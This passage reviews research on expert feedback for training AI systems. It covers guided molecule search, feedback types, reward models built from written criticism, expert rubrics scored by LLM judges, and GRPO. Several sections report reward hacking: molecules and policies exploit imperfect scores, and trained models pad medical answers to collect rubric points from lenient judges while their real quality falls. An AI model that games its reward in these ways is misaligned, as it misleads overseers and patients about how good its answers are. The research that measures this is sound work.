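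In many projects, a chemist sees the molecules only after the search is over. *MADDIE* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for drug discovery in which a domain expert mainly checked the quality of the finished molecules. The researchers suggest that experts could in future flag undesirable structures during the search, for reasons that current software does not capture, and that even occasional feedback of this kind might help.

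Robinson, Weissbach and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS*, published in May, had already put chemists in the middle of a search. Their tool uses a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of molecules, combines parts of the best ones, makes small changes and repeats the process with the highest-scoring results. Between rounds, a chemist can change the weights in the scoring function, add or remove properties, and penalise structures she distrusts. She can also delete molecules, choose which ones to combine, or redraw them by hand. None of this requires programming. (A later section covers direct control in other fields.)

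This lets the chemist act on judgements she cannot express as a formula. If a molecule looks wrong, she can delete it without explaining why. She can also have the tool highlight a suspicious structure without penalising it, and decide case by case. Because she sees the effects of her scoring function during the search, she can correct it when it starts to favour something she did not foresee.

Robinson and colleagues compared one ordinary run with one expert-guided run. Both searched for safe and sustainable antioxidants, starting with the same molecules and the same scoring function. The ordinary run stopped after 20 rounds without improvement, while the expert decided when to end the guided run. They then examined the 100 best molecules from each.

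| | Ordinary run | Guided run |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules for which software found a way to make them | 32 | 65 |
| Different basic structures | 3 | 20 |

The software in the first row performs *retrosynthesis*, working backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist can obtain. The scoring function included ease of synthesis only through the SA score, a quick but less accurate estimate.

The ordinary run scored higher on the original function, partly because the expert had changed the function along the way and was no longer optimising the original. But the ordinary run's molecules also showed signs of reward hacking. Most were single rings crowded with hydroxyl groups (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom), which raise the predicted antioxidant activity but can make a molecule unstable and hard to make. About half also contained a type of amine that can indicate toxicity. Qualities that the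 function measured badly, or not at all, had probably got worse as the score rose.

With only one run of each kind, chance may explain part of the difference, and the comparison cannot show which of the expert's interventions helped. Only two scientists tried the tool. They rated its usefulness at 4.5 out of 5 but its intuitiveness at 3.5, mainly because they found the genetic algorithm hard to understand. Only three environmental scientists compared the two lists of molecules, without knowing which was which. They slightly preferred the guided list, but they saw possible stability problems in both and stressed their uncertainty, because hardly any similar compounds have been tested in the laboratory for hazard or performance.

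## Feedback that says what is wrong and why

Chemists who mark a suspicious group of atoms or redraw a molecule give more information than a verdict alone would, but their software could use only part of it. Researchers in robotics, translation and language modelling have tried to use more of this kind of feedback in training.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback by nine properties, such as whether it evaluates behaviour, instructs the system or describes what matters in general. The main types look like this in the fever case.

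| Type | What the physician might do |
|---|---|
| Rating | Give the answer 2 out of 10 |
| Comparison | Say that another answer is better |
| Correction | Insert "How old is your child?" and adjust the advice |
| Demonstration | Write a complete answer herself |
| Description | State that age matters more than tone in any question about fever |

A rating can apply to a whole answer or to a few marked words. Written criticism can provide any of these types of feedback, often several in one sentence.

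### From a remark to a reward

In the framework of Metz and colleagues, the interface first records a *measurement*, m, which may be a click, a slider position or a sentence. A *translation algorithm*, φ, then converts it into two things:

φ(m) → (target, reward value)

The target is whatever the feedback is about, such as one word, one answer or a feature that many answers share. The reward value is the number that training uses. A thumbs-down is trivial to translate into a target and a value, because the target is the answer on the screen and the value is −1. Most machine learning research assumes feedback this simple.

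A comment must be interpreted before it can be used in training. One simple method is a sentiment classifier, a model that scores how positive or negative a text is as −1, 0 or +1. Suppose the physician writes, "Friendly and clear, but you must ask how old the child is." The classifier might return 0 because the praise and the criticism cancel out. If it returns −1 for the whole answer, training penalises the friendliness and clarity along with the omission.

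A number with three possible values carries at most log2(3) ≈ 1.6 bits, and by the data processing inequality no later step can recover the rest of her comment from it. A better translation would give +1 to the tone and −1 to the missing question. The objective would also need a feature for asking the child's age, or the −1 could not be applied.

Some remarks are about the expert's own reliability and should not be turned into rewards. For example, the physician might add that she treats only adults. Metz and colleagues call this meta-level feedback and suggest using it as context for interpreting her other answers.

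### What a reason adds to a choice

Suppose a reward model scores answers by three features, each equal to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't: asking for the child's age, a friendly tone, and a recommendation of fluids. The reward is w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + w3 × f3. Answer A asks for the age but is curt, so its features are (1, 0, 1). Answer B is friendly but never asks, so its features are (0, 1, 1). The physician prefers A, which means that

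r(A) − r(B) = (w1 + w3) − (w2 + w3) = w1 − w2 > 0

Her choice shows only that w1 exceeds w2. Weights of 5 and 3 would fit, but so would −1 and −2, which penalise asking for the age. If she adds, "because of the first feature, the second does not matter", then w2 is zero and w1 must be positive. Neither her choice nor her reason determines w3, because both answers recommend fluids.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, built a training method on this idea. Besides asking which of two examples a person prefers, their system asks about individual features, for instance which of two mushrooms has the better colour. It then minimises a combined penalty:

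loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole examples + β × loss on features

Both losses use the Bradley–Terry formula, and a β of 0.5 worked best. The person choosing between two examples also says in words which features decided the choice. The system assumes that the features she doesn't mention were irrelevant to that choice, and creates new comparisons by swapping their values between the two examples while keeping her verdict. If five of these features differ between the examples, one answer yields up to 31 extra comparisons.

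In the fever example, swapping the tone gives (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Counting the first as the winner means that w1 + w2 > 0. Together with the original choice, this shows only that w1 is positive and larger than the size of w2, a weaker statement than the physician's. But the Bradley–Terry penalty on these two comparisons is lowest when w2 is zero, so training pulls w2 toward zero. That is right if she doesn't care about tone, but if she left it out only because age mattered more, it is wrong and other comparisons will have to correct it.

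In simulations with mushrooms that varied in six features, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than plain comparisons did. Its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. It also did better when real people described which flights they wanted and a language model turned each description into a list of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 crowd workers and gave each of them 30 mushroom questions in one of three forms. The 12 who answered questions about features as well as whole mushrooms took significantly longer than the 12 who only compared mushrooms, and found the task harder and more frustrating. The 12 who also described their reasons showed no significant increase in time or frustration, even though they had the most to do. The researchers think that describing what matters comes more naturally than judging every feature, but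 with groups this small, a real increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

The researchers also gave participants the reward function and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they knew exactly why one mushroom was better than another. A physician who relies on tacit knowledge has no such formula. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences do not break down into features. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or colour in general.

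### Marking the fault or correcting it

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, to mark and correct errors in machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Each participant clicked on the wrong words in 100 sentences and corrected another 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

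The researchers trained the translation system to imitate the corrected sentences. To train it on the marks, they gave each word a weight of 0.5 if the participant had left it unmarked and −0.5 if the participant had marked it. Training then made the unmarked words more likely and the marked words less likely.

Marking fails when something is missing. Participants could not mark an omitted word or a wrong word order, and they asked for a way to do so. The fever answer has the same problem, because it contains no word that is wrong for every child. In a similar task in the 2024 paper *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, three professional translators with expertise in IT were told to mark only words they would edit or delete, so they had no way to mark an omission either.

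A correction can supply what is missing, but people asked to correct tend to change too much. Kreutzer and colleagues' participants left 273 sentences, about a quarter, unmarked when marking, but only three unchanged when correcting. They could also miss an error in a sentence that read well. The system had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the mistake remained after correction. Training a model to imitate a corrected text treats every word the expert didn't change as approved.

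In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in long answers, ticked reasons from a list and could add comments. The model that had written the answer then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each revision produced a training pair in which the new version counted as better than the one before.

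Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark passages in two answers and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds just to choose. They marked about ten passages per pair, so each mark added less than four seconds. This is plausible if people already have to find the faults to choose, as CH-Wang and colleagues suggest.

The researchers trained one model on each kind of data and had people compare their outputs. The model trained on successive revisions reached an Elo rating of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary choices reached 1465, a gap of 169 points, which predicts that the first would win about 73% of comparisons. The test was small, with 263 comparisons over 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

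This is good evidence for marking and revising together, but the study did not test how much the annotators' reasons contributed. The model might have revised a passage just as well from the mark alone. The model also had to interpret the reasons, and fixing one fault may introduce another. CH-Wang and colleagues note that intermediate versions could be worse than the original because their parts no longer fit together.

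### Training on written criticism

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress criticism. Some keep the full text as an input during training, while others reduce it to a single number. Keeping the text preserves the most information, but the model may learn to follow even mistaken criticism.

A further difficulty is that a user will not supply a physician's criticism with each question. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary training over several turns taught a model to revise well after criticism but hardly improved its first attempts. They therefore trained the first attempt to resemble the revision:

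1. The model answers a question.
2. A judge criticises the answer.
3. The model revises it, with the criticism in view.
4. Training makes the revised answer more or less likely as a response to the original question alone.

The direction and strength of the last step depend on the revised answer's score minus the average score of the first attempts. If the first attempts at the fever question average 0.5 and a revision scores 0.9, the difference is 0.4 and training reinforces the revision. But if the scoring rule ignores whether an answer asks for the child's age, a revision that adds this question may also score 0.5. Training will then not reinforce it, even though the criticism was correct and the model followed it.

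Song and colleagues also trained models to predict the criticism itself, which lets the words affect training directly. Both methods outperformed standard reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

Criticism can also improve the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small language model to write short stories. A stronger model stood in for the expert, wrote a detailed assessment of each story and gave it a score. A small reward model learned to reproduce these assessments and then graded the stories that the language model wrote during training. Periodically, the expert assessed new stories and the researchers updated the reward model.

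With full assessments, this achieved about 80% of the improvement that came from having the expert score every story, using up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of the improvement using three times fewer. A reward model trained only on the scores from the same number of assessments was much easier to exploit. Within 200 training steps of each update, the policy's reward was rising while the expert's scores fell. In another test, the reward model learned as much from the criticism alone as from the criticism and scores together, which suggests that an expert who writes a good explanation might not need to give a score.

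However, the two reward models differed in more than the information they were trained on. The one trained on text wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score directly, so some of the advantage may come from reasoning first. The "expert" was also a language model. The lightest version started with 3,000 of its assessments, which would take a physician 250 hours to write at five minutes each.

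Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used criticism written by people. They studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers, and found that correct choices often came with bad explanations. This happened in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can choose correctly for the wrong reason and still earn full reward.

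The method gives no reward for a wrong choice, a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and a bonus if the model's explanation matches the human one. Another language model extracts the main points from both explanations and measures their overlap. Across seven tests, reward models trained with the bonus averaged 63.4% correct choices, and those trained without it averaged 61.6%. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but that is not the average of its seven scores.) LLM judges then compared chatbots trained with each kind of reward model. They preferred the chatbot whose reward model was trained with the bonus in 52% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39%, with the rest tied.

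Here, a language model interprets every human explanation. It separates central points from quibbles, and the result of each comparison is only "match" or "no match". That result still depends on the reason, unlike an ordinary preference label. The model the researchers chose agreed with their own labels on 86% of 49 examples, but it could still discard a specialist's most important point.

Since specialists can explain only some of their judgements, engineers will often have to combine explained and unexplained labels. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus only on examples with explanations, the model did worse than with labels alone. They solved this by training a second model to predict the bonus for unexplained examples and updating it throughout training. This worked about as well as having human explanations for every example, at least on data similar to the examples people had explained.

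### Letting the system ask

Experts don't need to explain every judgement if the system asks for an explanation only when one would help. Metz and colleagues describe choosing both the example and the type of feedback by *expected information gain*, which is how much the expert's reply would reduce the system's uncertainty on average.

Suppose a physician rejects an answer that has exactly one of five possible faults, all equally likely. Naming the fault would provide log2(5) = 2.3 bits. The system could instead identify it by asking yes-or-no questions that divide the remaining faults as evenly as possible. This would take 2.4 questions on average, or 24 seconds if each takes ten seconds. Reading and judging another answer might take her five minutes and yield at most one more bit. Once an expert has understood a difficult case, a few follow-up questions can reveal more about it in little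 time.

But the system can ask only about faults on its list. If the response failed to ask for the child's age and that fault is not among the five, the questions will lead to the wrong fault or to none. An open question such as "What else is wrong?" avoids this, though the system then has to interpret free text again. Specific questions may also suggest reasons the expert didn't have. A physician who sees "Was the tone a problem?" may agree because it sounds plausible, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study gave plausible reasons for choosing stockings.

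In Peng and colleagues' user study, questions about every feature slowed people down and frustrated them, but those questions followed a fixed form. A system that chose its questions well would need fewer, but it might also interrupt an expert more unpredictably. Metz and colleagues suggest tracking response times during a session, which would help show when questions are becoming a burden.

The kind of feedback an expert chooses to give can also be informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person who can either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. A learner that also used this choice as evidence could rule out more reward functions than one that didn't, unless the person chose at random. Similarly, a physician who usually clicks "bad" but stops to write a paragraph probably considers the fault important. A form that required a paragraph every time would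 hide that signal.

### Whether more detail is worth the effort

Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment is a good test of whether detail helps, because they also trained on the same feedback with the detail removed. They replaced each set of marks or corrections with one number for the whole sentence, based on the share of words the participant had marked or changed. The scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

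| Feedback used in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| Corrections | 24.6 |
| Corrections, one-fifth of the data | 24.1 |
| Marked words | 24.6 |
| Words marked at random | 24.1 |
| One number per sentence, from corrections | 24.6 |
| One number per sentence, from marks | 24.5 |

Feedback on how much was wrong worked almost as well as feedback on where the errors were. Marking errors was also a better use of time than correcting them, since one-fifth of the corrections took about as long as all the marks. These results weigh against collecting detail for its own sake. But the differences are all small, and BLEU can penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference. The participants had also gone through each sentence word by word before the researchers calculated a number, and someone asked only for the number might have read less carefully.

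Combining types of feedback doesn't reliably help either. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six types, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions, in ten robotics and driving tasks. Descriptions generally led to the best policies and still worked well when they contained random errors. Averaging the rewards learned from all six types matched the best single type for a simulated running robot, but did no better than the average single type for a walking robot. An engineer who adds more types of feedback may therefore dilute the most useful one.

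No people took part in these simulations, which probably made the descriptions look more useful than they would be with real experts. The computer produced each description by grouping similar moments of behaviour and reporting their average true reward. A nurse who says that a robot should be gentler gives no such number, and the system must work out which movements she means. People's language is often even less precise, as when a physician calls an answer "too clinical" and may want a warmer tone or fewer technical terms. Zhao and colleagues' coding agent offers one remedy by writing out its interpretation for clinicians to correct, but checking the interpretation takes more of the expert's time.

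Explanations are harder to deal with when they don't match the expert's judgement, as may have happened with Lin and colleagues' specialists. A system that treats such explanations as accurate could learn a false account of what the expert values, and each additional explanation might increase its confidence in that account.

But the judgement is not always a better guide than the explanation. A shopping assistant trained on the stocking shoppers' choices would learn to pick whatever was on the right. One trained on their explanations might come closer to what they wanted, even though they had not chosen for the reasons they gave.

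An engineer can at least find out when an expert's explanation conflicts with her choices. If a physician says that tone does not matter, the engineer can set its weight in the reward to zero and check whether the reward still predicts her choices between answers she has not yet explained. If it fails mainly on pairs that differ in tone, either her explanation or the system's interpretation of it may be wrong. The engineer can then show her a few of those pairs and ask whether she stands by her choices or her explanation.

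## Rubrics written with experts and applied by language models

A model may write hundreds of thousands of answers during training, too many for an expert to explain her verdict on each one. Instead, experts write a rubric once, stating the criteria that matter and their weights. An LLM judge then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into a reward.

### Criteria, points and who writes them

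Many medical rubrics follow the format of OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations and criteria that physicians wrote for each one. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain that every criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes an error or a danger. The score for an answer is

score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points

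Suppose the fever rubric still gives 5 points for the child's age, 3 for warning signs and 2 for fluids, but also subtracts 6 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that covers the first three and recommends aspirin scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 6) / 10 = 0.4.

The engineer also makes choices that the physician may never hear about. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that sets out these choices, such as what to do when the judge can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion. Suppose an answer recommends fluids but never asks the child's age, and the judge is undecided about the warning signs. The score is 2/10, or 0.2, if the engineer counts the undecided criterion as unmet, and 2/7, or 0.29, if the engineer leaves it out.

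Language models can do much of the drafting. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with about 1,000 criteria, for Japan. A language model proposed a Japanese version of each criterion and cited its sources, and medical specialists then accepted, rewrote or deleted it. They accepted the model's proposal for 81% of criteria and wrote only 4% from scratch. The model was good at replacing emergency numbers, drug names and guidelines, but it tended to add detail. The specialists had to split overloaded criteria, remove redundant ones and correct point values, partly because the researchers had told the model not to change the point values.

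Expert-written criteria can also be wrong. More than a third of the problems that the Japanese reviewers corrected came from HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. A test with a few such mistakes can still be useful, but a model trained on them learns to leave out first-aid instructions that it should give.

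Other criteria are right only where the physician works. In a chest pain case from Brazil, one criterion required the Brazilian emergency numbers. The researchers had 18 models answer the case in Japanese three times each, and all 54 answers failed. When the criterion required the Japanese number instead, 48 of the same answers passed.

### When every answer in a group earns the same reward

To train on such scores, engineers often use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, often eight, and each receives a reward. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

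advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.21, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, the software sets every advantage to zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when the reward is binary. Suppose each answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all G succeed is p × p × … × p, or p^G, and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. The two cannot happen together, so the chance that a group gives no signal is

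p^G + (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 0.00000001 + 0.43, or 0.43, so the model learns nothing from 43% of such groups. The figure is 92% for a harder prompt with p = 0.01 and below 1% for one with p = 0.5. Generating 16 answers instead of eight lowers the 43% to 19%, but doubles the compute needed. A reward with more levels takes less compute if it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

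GRPO also discards information about how far apart scores are. Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.50 and one scores higher. The better answer's advantage is 2.65 whether it scored 0.51 or 1.00, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. An answer that scores higher by meeting a trivial criterion therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores higher by avoiding a fatal error. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The points that a physician assigns still affect which answers score higher, but in a group like this one they don't affect the size of the advantage.

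### A rubric from about a hundred graded examples

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, wanted a finer reward from a small amount of expert time. They work at the investment company Vanguard, where an AI system may have to turn a customer's question into a good search query before it can look for the answer. Judging such a query requires knowledge of regulations and the company's vocabulary. Their method has four steps.

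1. *Collect judgements with reasons.* Experts grade about 100 pairs of a question and a rewritten query. They give 0, 1 or 2 for whether the documents that the query finds answer the question, and explain why.
2. *Turn the reasons into a rubric.* The explanations concern four qualities, which become criteria with weights: keeping the meaning of the question (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
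3. *Check the rubric.* Before training, the researchers compare an LLM judge's rubric scores with expert labels they have held back, and check that good rewrites score above poor ones in the order the experts prefer.
4. *Train.* The judge scores every new query, and GRPO uses the result.

The judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. A query with full marks on everything except specificity, where it gets 1, scores 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.15 = 0.875. The researchers blend this score with an automatic one. The automatic score is higher when documents containing the answer appear near the top of the search results, and lower when the query drops important words or is badly formed. The rubric makes up 15%, 30% or 45% of the combined score.

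The rubric keeps only part of what the experts said. The researchers based its criteria on the four general qualities rather than the individual faults the experts described, so a remark about one misused financial term appears only as "being specific". The labels held back to check the rubric come from the same sample of about 100 pairs, so the check can detect a badly wrong rubric but not a subtle error.

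The researchers trained a small language model with groups of eight queries and tested it on about 9,000 questions. Recall@3 is the share of questions whose answer appears in the top three search results. The last column shows how often the reward differed within a group before training.

| Method | Recall@3 | Groups with varying reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | – |
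| Binary reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Automatic score only | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Automatic score and 15% rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |
| Automatic score and 30% rubric | 73.6% | 43.9% |
| Automatic score and 45% rubric | 73.9% | 44.1% |

With the full reward, about 44% of groups gave the model something to learn from, compared with 6.5% under the binary reward. Recall@3 was up to 6 percentage points higher than under the binary reward. The gain over searching with the customer's own words was only 2 points, because the model trained on the binary reward did worse than no rewriting.

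The table also separates the rubric's effect on how much the reward varies from its effect on what the model learns. Nearly all the extra variation came from the automatic score, and the rubric added about 3 points to it. But the automatic score alone did not change Recall@3 compared with no rewriting, while the versions with the rubric improved it. The improvement is similar at all three weights and too large to be explained by which questions were in the test. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward needs enough variation for the model to learn at all, and suitable content for it to learn the right thing. Two other LLM judges, which were not used in training and did not see the rubric, also gave slightly higher marks to answers based on the rubric-trained queries.

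The binary reward lost far more groups than the 43% in the worked example. In a separate measurement, all eight queries failed in 18% of groups. If that figure applies here, all eight succeeded in about 75% of groups, so most of the lost groups came from questions that were too easy rather than too hard. A finer reward can still rank eight successful queries, but this helps less in practice when every query already finds the answer.

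How much the experts contributed is uncertain for two reasons. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a general collection, not from financial documents. The automatic score relied on their known answers, so the method has not been tested in the setting it was designed for, where no such check exists. The comparison also lacks a rubric written by someone without financial expertise. An engineer might well have guessed that a question's meaning, names and details should be kept.

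### Two different answers with the same score

Even a rubric with many criteria can give different answers the same score. Suppose answer A only asks the child's age, while answer B lists warning signs and recommends fluids but never asks the age. A earns 5 points out of 10, and B earns 3 + 2 = 5. The physician might think A starts a safe conversation and B could falsely reassure the parents of a sick baby, but GRPO treats the two as equal.

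Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, proposed in September 2026 to break such ties with a method from educational testing. In an examination, solving a hard problem says more about a strong student than solving an easy one, and some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others. The method treats criteria like examination questions. The chance that an answer of quality z meets a criterion is

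P(met) = Φ(a × (z − b))

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The criterion's *difficulty*, b, is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it. Its *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A neural network estimates both numbers from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps adjusting them as the model improves. The computer then looks for the quality that best explains an answer's whole pattern of marks, starting from the assumption that extreme quality is rare, and uses it as the reward.

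Suppose fluids are easy (b = −1), warning signs are average (b = 0), asking the age is hard (b = 1), and every discrimination is 1. The best estimate of quality is then about −0.25 for answer A and 0.34 for answer B. This breaks the tie in favor of B, which never asks the child's age. A failed the two easier criteria, so it looks like a weak answer that met the hard one by luck. If asking the age had a discrimination of 3, A would score higher than B.

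This calculation does not use the physician's points, which reflect how much each criterion matters. Discrimination instead measures how strongly a criterion indicates general quality, and the method assumes that all criteria reflect one such quality. That assumption is plausible for a chemistry exam, but less so for a rubric in which one criterion protects a baby's life and the others make the answer more complete.

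In the main test, the method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets from medicine, science and general tasks. It did equally well when Yazdani and colleagues scored the answers with the original points, so ignoring the points during training did no visible harm on average. On the harder medical and scientific criteria, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points. But the researchers trained each version only once. With two other language models, the differences from ordinary GRPO were −0.2 and 0.1 points.

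The practical benefit may instead be faster training. The same estimates show which criteria are worth checking, since a criterion that nearly every answer meets gives the system little information. When the judge checked only half the criteria, selected using these estimates, the results stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full checking, and each training step in medicine and science took about a quarter less time. But a safety criterion that the model nearly always meets would be among the first to go unchecked, much as the developers of the teaching chatbot dropped criteria with perfect scores.

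### How far judges agree with specialists

An LLM judge replaces the assistant who copies the physician's verdicts into a spreadsheet, but it has to interpret her criteria in cases she has never seen. Researchers measure how well it does this by comparing its marks with specialists' marks.

The plain share of agreement can mislead. If physicians mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 90% of the time. Many studies therefore use *macro-F1*. For each of the two marks, F1 is

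2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly given + wrongly withheld)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. The judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 180/190 = 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of medical models, uses the measure for this reason.

| Task | LLM judge | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
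| Choosing between answers on diet | GPT-4 | 64% | 75% |
| Choosing between answers on mental health | GPT-4 | 60% | 72% |
| HealthBench criteria | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| HealthBench criteria | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| *JHealthBench-L* criteria | Nine configurations | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.76 |

The percentages are rates of agreement, where random choice would give 50%, and the other figures are macro-F1. The first two rows come from *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), in which ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between pairs of answers and gave their reasons. The specialists often objected to harmful content that the judge had missed. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The judge tended to favour detail, while the specialists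 wanted advice that a worried client could take in. Telling the judge to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised overall agreement by 4 points. But agreement with the psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, based on only about ten questions.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and these judges had to make an overall choice without a rubric. With specific criteria and newer models, judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 on 3,000 HealthBench answers and got almost the same result, 0.707 compared with the published 0.709. The second HealthBench row comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the average physician on emergency referrals but did worse at judging whether an answer had the right level of complexity.

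The comparison in the last row somewhat favors the judges. Hisada and colleagues compared the judges with labels that a group of physicians and researchers had agreed on after discussing disagreements, while the figure for physicians compares two individuals before any discussion. A judge that stays close to the consensus will easily score higher than an individual with strong opinions.

Averages also hide particular weaknesses. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a judge agreed with human graders on 78% of decisions about chemistry examination answers, and on 81% after seeing five marked examples. On a set of chatbot answers, the same judge recognised 70% of those that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Such a judge would do little to stop an optimiser from gaining points by writing more.

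Judges with equal agreement can still differ in how safe they are to use in training. A single judge tends to repeat the same error on every similar answer, and training rewards the model for answers that trigger that error.

### What training does to a judge's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then marked the same answers against the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three other models rejected.

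On ordinary medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three models 83% of the time. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, which had agreed with the majority 92% of the time on ordinary answers in both fields, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training produces.

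The judge made three kinds of mistakes, roughly equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

The three reference models are not experts, but their marks had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 against those of medical and scientific specialists. The counts are also conservative, since a mistake counted only if all three models rejected it.

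### Higher scores and worse answers

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the medical model they had trained with the stronger judge against answers from the untrained model. The judges favoured the trained model on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78% when they did not. Training had raised the answers' completeness by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered their accuracy by 0.9, their relevance by 1.1 and their conciseness by 2.9.

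Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less one-sided, but 76% of their points still reward an answer for what it contains.

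*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal and traced much of it to how points are added up. Its *coverage* score uses HealthBench's criteria for each conversation and is the kind of score that published work usually reports. Its *appropriateness* score uses criteria that physicians had agreed on for many conversations and that the training rubrics did not include, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training in medicine, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

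One prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

The reason is that the reward favors mentioning relevant items over getting the important decisions right. Before any training, the researchers edited 300 medical answers and recorded how the score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning to decide how urgent a case is, but it can easily add a reminder to drink fluids. If a rubric gives 5 points for the right decision and 1 point for each of ten minor items, an answer with the right decision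 and two minor items scores 7/15, or 0.47, while one with the wrong decision and nine minor items scores 9/15, or 0.60.

The effect differed widely between fields. In a comparison with 200 prompts per field, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Naming an item without developing it earned many rubric points in medicine but no measurable amount in writing or science. Appropriateness still fell in science because the model could earn rubric points with correct but unrequested material. The researchers do not establish why writing improved, but suggest that models may work new material into a story where they would append it to medical advice.

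### Criteria that must hold together

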